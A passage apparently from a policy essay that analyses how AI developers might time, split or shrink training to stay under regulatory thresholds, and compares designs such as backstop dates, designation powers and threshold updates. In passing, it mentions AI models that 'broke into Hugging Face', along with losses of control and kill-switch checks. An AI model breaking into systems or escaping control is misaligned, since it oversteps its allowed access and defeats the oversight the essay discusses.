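| Yearly line of 5 | Mid-August, year 3 | A year for a pause of four and a half months | $31 million for the first pause |
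| Stock line of 10, backstop at the start of year 4 | 1 July, year 3 | Six months at most | $8 million at most |

The yearly line is the easiest to exploit. The firm stops in mid-August, just before it passes 5 units, and resumes in January, when the count returns to zero. It doesn't reach 5 again until the following August. The pause costs $9 million in profit but avoids a full year of duties, and the firm can repeat it every year.

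With the stock line alone, the firm can keep waiting until the postponed work would earn more than $3.3 million a month. The backstop ends the wait after six months.

A date at the start of year 3 leaves the firm even less to gain, but choosing the date depends on a forecast. If the firm grew twice as fast, using 4 units in year 1 and 8 in year 2, it would reach 10 at the end of September in year 2. Under the stock line, the duty would start then, three months before the date.

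The combined design also discourages rushing. If the firm moved 2 units of work from year 3 to year 2 to get more done before the backstop, it would cross the stock line two months earlier and pay $6.7 million more in duties. Under a date trigger that exempted earlier work, the same rush could save the firm money.

A legislature still has to choose the backstop date carefully. Each month later adds $1.3 million to the firm's possible gain, but a date set before most firms would cross the stock line turns the design into an ordinary date trigger for them.

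Present compute thresholds need some adapting because they count each model's training compute separately. A law could apply its duties to any developer that trains a model above 10²⁶ operations and, from 1 January 2029, to any developer that has trained one above 10²⁵. A developer that stopped at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations would then only postpone the duties.

Backstops can also guard against government delays. In the federal FRONTIER Act bill, the heaviest duties don't start until the government licenses a verification organisation that can do the work. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the application requirements and criteria for similar organisations. If an agency misses such a deadline, any duty that depends on it is delayed too. A law could instead let developers use another qualified auditor from a set date until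 the government licenses a verification organisation.

### Longer windows and larger groups

Averaging over a year makes brief dips like the banks' nearly useless, but it also delays the duties for a fast-growing company. Suppose a developer's revenue in four successive quarters is $60 million, $90 million, $135 million and $200 million. Its yearly total is $485 million, below the $500 million threshold, although its latest quarter implies $800 million a year. A law could start the duties when either figure passes $500 million, and end them only after the yearly total has stayed below the threshold for another year.

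A slow exit makes it more expensive to come under the rules. A company that expects one exceptional year would face at least two years of duties, costing $80 million instead of $40 million. The range it should avoid would then extend to $900 million instead of $700 million. A company that expects to keep growing would be unaffected because it would never use the exit. The regulator could shorten the exit period for companies that can show the increase was temporary, but it would then have to judge their forecasts.

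Grouping related models prevents a different kind of avoidance, in which a lab splits training across several versions. Suppose a lab spends 7 × 10²⁵ operations on a shared base model and then 2 × 10²⁵ on each of two specialised versions. Each version has a total of 9 × 10²⁵, which is below 10²⁶. If the rule instead counted everything built on the same weights, with the base counted once, the total would be 11 × 10²⁵, which is above it. The lab could escape that rule by training two separate base models, but the second would cost about $98 million at the prices assumed earlier, more than twice the cost of a year of the duties in the example.

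Grouping can discourage arrangements that are useful for other reasons. A lab near the threshold might release one general model instead of two specialised ones, and a large company might buy 49% of a start-up instead of a controlling stake. The regulator needs to know which companies control others and which models share weights, and it can't rely entirely on what companies report. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a policy can fail if each company decides for itself whether it is covered. Research they cite on a New York City law about hiring software found published audits from only 18 of 391 employers.

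### Old baselines and temporary exemptions

A regulator can base a quota on figures from before anyone proposed it only if somebody kept the records. *SB 53* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) lists what a developer must publish about each model, including its release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. If California later wanted to divide a compute quota according to past use, it would have to reconstruct the figures from company accounts and cloud bills. Collecting compute figures now would avoid this, but to keep companies from inflating them, the state would have to commit early to basing the quota on a period that had already ended.

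Exemptions for existing products cause less rushing if they expire. In the earlier example, a supplier of hiring software could avoid €1 million in compliance costs over the product's life by spending €300,000 to launch before the duties began. If the product lasts ten years and the compliance costs are evenly spread, a two-year exemption would save only €200,000, which is less than the cost of launching early.

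That result depends on suppliers believing that the exemption will expire on schedule. Even a one-in-eight chance that the government will later make it permanent raises its expected value to €300,000. Europe has already postponed its high-risk duties, so a supplier might well think the chance is higher. A government could make the expiry date more credible by reducing the exemption gradually, for instance by requiring incident reports after six months and full documentation after two years. Fewer companies would then reach the expiry date entirely unprepared and ask for more time.

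### The power to designate a model below the threshold

A developer gains less by staying just under a threshold if an official can apply the duties anyway. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those the Act presumes above it (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 51*). The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent members (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include the number of parameters, dataset size, benchmark results and the number of users, with 10,000 registered business users as one sign of a large impact.

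The effect on a developer can be calculated. Suppose that crossing a compute threshold brings duties costing $40 million over a model's life, and that stopping short gives up $30 million of profit. Without a designation power, stopping short saves $10 million. If the chance of designation is q, it pays only when

40 × (1 − q) > 30,

or when q is below 25%. The regulator therefore doesn't have to find every model just under the threshold to make stopping there unprofitable.

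Under Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, the Commission can use the same power to designate a model that it didn't know had met the conditions, or whose provider failed to give notice. But the Commission has to learn something about a model below the threshold before it can designate it, and developers of such models file fewer reports. A small team would probably have to concentrate on the models that attract public attention.

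Designation makes planning harder even for companies that aren't trying to avoid the rules. A start-up with a model at 5 × 10²⁴ operations can't be certain that it has no systemic-risk duties. Some start-ups may withhold useful features or limit their user numbers to look less important. The regulator would reassure most of them if it published a lower limit and promised not to designate anyone below it. If that limit were a tenth of the main threshold, a developer would have to cut a threshold-sized training run by at least 90% to be sure of avoiding designation.

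### Three ways to update a threshold

To keep a threshold current, lawmakers can write a formula into the law, ask an agency for recommendations or let a regulator change the threshold. A formula is the most predictable. If the threshold were a tenth of the largest training run so far, a run of 2 × 10²⁷ operations would set it at 2 × 10²⁶. The leading lab's largest model would always be covered, since it would be ten times the threshold. But by training a model twice as large, the lab would double the threshold and exempt every rival model between 2 and 4 × 10²⁶. A rival with a model in that range would have reason to wait for the leader's larger run.

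A formula can also adjust a limit as training becomes more efficient. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a limit on training runs that would be adjusted when a model reaches a given performance with less compute than before. If a score that once took 10²⁶ operations now takes 4 × 10²⁵, for example, the limit would fall by 60%. They also recommend a substantial safety margin, because performance tests are imprecise. Under such a rule, a lab that discovered a more efficient method would have reason to keep quiet about it.

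One formula raises the threshold as budgets grow, and the other lowers it as methods improve. A legislature needs the first if it wants to watch the leading companies and the second if it is worried about a particular ability. The definitions in California and the EU suggest a focus on the leading companies. California's statute requires the state to update its terms so that they apply to models "at the frontier", and the EU Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

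California chose yearly recommendations, in which the Department of Technology advises and the legislature decides. The vetoed SB 1047 would instead have had a state agency update its definition by yearly regulation, according to LegiPlex. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* lists five things the department must take into account:

- similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, with a duty to match a federal definition where that is consistent with the act's purposes
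- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether a developer can tell before training or release that the law will cover it
- how simple it is to decide who is covered
- whether outsiders can verify the answer

No common measure does well on all of the last three.

| Measure | Known before training? | Simple to apply? | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
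| Training compute | Usually, from the plan | Only with an agreed list of what counts | With access to data-centre records |
| Last year's revenue | Yes, for training that starts this year | Mostly | With audited accounts |
| Result of a capability test | No | Depends on the test | With access to the model |

None of the five items directly covers how easily a developer could stay below the threshold, although verification makes it harder to use false figures. The department could still consider this by asking what a developer would lose by coming in 5% lower. The developer might have to postpone a few contracts to reduce its revenue, or accept a slightly weaker model to reduce its compute.

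The timing of the review is also awkward. The California Department of Technology said it would consider only comments received before 1 June 2026, weeks before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Unless the legislature uses an urgency procedure, a bill passed in 2027 in response to the department's first report would take effect in January 2028. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that this system may suit a state whose legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, but that Congress can take years to amend a law even when most people agree on the change.

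The European Commission can change its compute threshold by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. In practice, this has been slower than the law allows. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission would brief governments that September on plans for an update (*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, 2025). An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis (*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). By April 2026, the Commission still had not committed to a change (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The threshold was still 10²⁵ in December 2026.

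### Waiting for the update itself

When companies expect a threshold to change, they have a new reason to wait or rush. Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the European duties would cost it $12 million over the model's two-year life. The developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the Commission will raise the threshold to 10²⁶ within six months.

If the higher threshold applied only to models trained after the change, waiting six months to train would save the developer $6 million on average, so waiting would be worthwhile if the model earned less than $1 million a month. If the threshold also applied to models trained earlier, the developer could train now and still benefit later. Waiting would then save only $1.5 million on average, and would be worthwhile only if the model earned less than $250,000 a month.

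A threshold that may fall gives developers a reason to hurry. A developer planning a model of 5 × 10²⁵ operations might start early if California seemed likely to lower its threshold to 10²⁵ and exempt existing models. Here too, treating old and new models alike removes most of the incentive. This works best for duties that a developer can take on at any time, such as testing a model or reporting incidents, and badly for records of training data, which a developer may be unable to recover years later.

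Changing thresholds regularly and by small amounts would also help, for the same reason that steps do. If a threshold rose by a fifth every year, few developers would find it worth holding a model back until the next increase. They would gain much more by timing a model around a rare tenfold change. Officials could only raise the thresholds in the FRONTIER Act bill, so developers near a threshold would mainly have reason to wait rather than rush.

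### What could go wrong with a combined rule

Every extra condition makes a law more complicated, and American companies already deal with several legislatures. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* compares state proposals, including a Michigan bill with no compute test that would cover anyone who had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. New York chose uniformity. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the state's March 2026 amendments adopted California's language and dropped both a test based on training cost and the coverage of distilled models. This gave companies one definition to follow, but New York lost a provision aimed at models that inherit their abilities from larger ones.

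Complex rules are most burdensome for companies near a threshold. A lab with a model at 10²⁷ operations and $50 billion of revenue doesn't need to calculate either figure precisely, but a lab near both thresholds may need lawyers and engineers to work out which duties it has. Legislators can limit this burden by choosing remedies that need little new measurement, such as a backstop date, an expiring exemption or a rule that adds up affiliates' revenue. Requiring detailed records of how models are related is harder to justify unless developers start splitting their models to avoid the law.

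Losing legal certainty is a more serious drawback. A company can plan for a backstop several years away, but not for an official's opinion of its next model. Besides setting a lower limit, the law could give a newly designated company several months to comply and let it ask for a ruling before training. Duties should not apply to conduct before the designation. These protections weaken the deterrent somewhat, because a company just below the threshold knows it will have time to adjust. They seem worthwhile for expensive duties, but if the only duty is a short report, they might cost more than the report.

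Backstops can apply to small firms that never came near the milestone. Without a minimum size, a university laboratory that had used 0.1 units of compute would take on the same duties in year 4 as a firm that had used 14 units. A minimum of 5 units would exempt the laboratory but not the larger firm, which passed that level fifteen months before the backstop. Firms close to 5 units would then have a reason to stay below that level. The legislature could reduce that incentive by giving firms between 5 and 10 units only the lighter duties.

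Political pressure is hardest to prevent where one official controls the threshold. Bertuzzi reported in 2025 that France and Germany pushed the Commission to raise the European threshold and ease the burden on local companies. They may also have been right that it was out of date, since independent experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. Outsiders can't easily tell a technical correction from a favour when both produce the same threshold. Published reasons, a fixed review date and advice from the scientific panel would help them tell the difference. A right of appeal would protect a company that an official had singled out.

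Lobbying pressure remains if the decision moves to the legislature. In California, amendments that addressed opponents' concerns removed the Attorney General's rulemaking power from SB 53. Most of the lobbying over a formula happens once, when lawmakers write it, though they can still amend it. A formula is probably most useful for routine changes, and discretion for covering a model that the formula missed.

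### Which trigger suits which duty

Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold that matches the rule's purpose. They also point out that a developer can't be expected to manage its training data in a particular way if it learns only after release that the rule applies. An expensive duty also makes avoidance more profitable. The table combines these considerations.

| Duty | Main trigger | Protection against timing |
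|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents | None; every developer reports | No threshold to avoid |
| Reporting on a model | Planned compute above a low line, such as 10²⁵ | Notice before training, with designation below the line |
| Testing | A set rise in compute or a set number of months, whichever comes first | A minimum standard and outside testers |
| Restricting release | The result of a dangerous-capability test | A required test before release, and emergency powers |
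| Capping an activity | An amount per period for the whole corporate group | Short and long windows, with an old baseline |

Reporting requirements can start early because few developers would shrink a leading model to avoid filing a document. Incident reporting hardly needs a threshold, since a developer with no serious incidents has nothing to report. In a September order, the Governor of California asked for a definition of reportable incidents that covers losses of control like the recent ones.

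Testing costs more, so the regulator has to limit which models it tests. Bommasani and colleagues think training compute may work best as a cheap first filter for finding companies that need closer attention. A regulator could then use a brief screen to decide which models need the full tests, and a calendar to decide when to run them. The Governor of California would have independent testers involved throughout training, development and deployment, which would leave a developer little control over when a dangerous ability is discovered.

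Restrictions on release should depend on what the model can do, because neither compute nor revenue is good enough evidence to justify blocking a product. A ban that costs a company $500 million a month also gives it a strong reason to influence the test, so somebody else should run the test. In an emergency, regulators can't wait for a scheduled test. California's proposals include a power to order an immediate shutdown, which would depend on an official's judgment instead of a threshold. A shutdown order is useless if the company can't carry it out, and Newsom's order also asked whether an independent organisation should check continually that a model's "kill switch" works.

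Caps need the most protection because they limit the activity a company wants to increase. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, think that early in 2027 California could pass a limit on the percentage of compute used for research and development. If the aim is to slow research, the limit should be an absolute amount, since a lab can meet a percentage limit by using more compute for other work.

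Starting the rule immediately would keep labs from rushing through the restricted research beforehand, but the state might not yet be able to verify their figures. It could begin with a loose cap on research compute, based on each lab's use in a quarter before the bill appeared, and tighten the cap when the evaluators were ready. A lab that had doubled its research compute after hearing of the bill would have to cut back on the first day.
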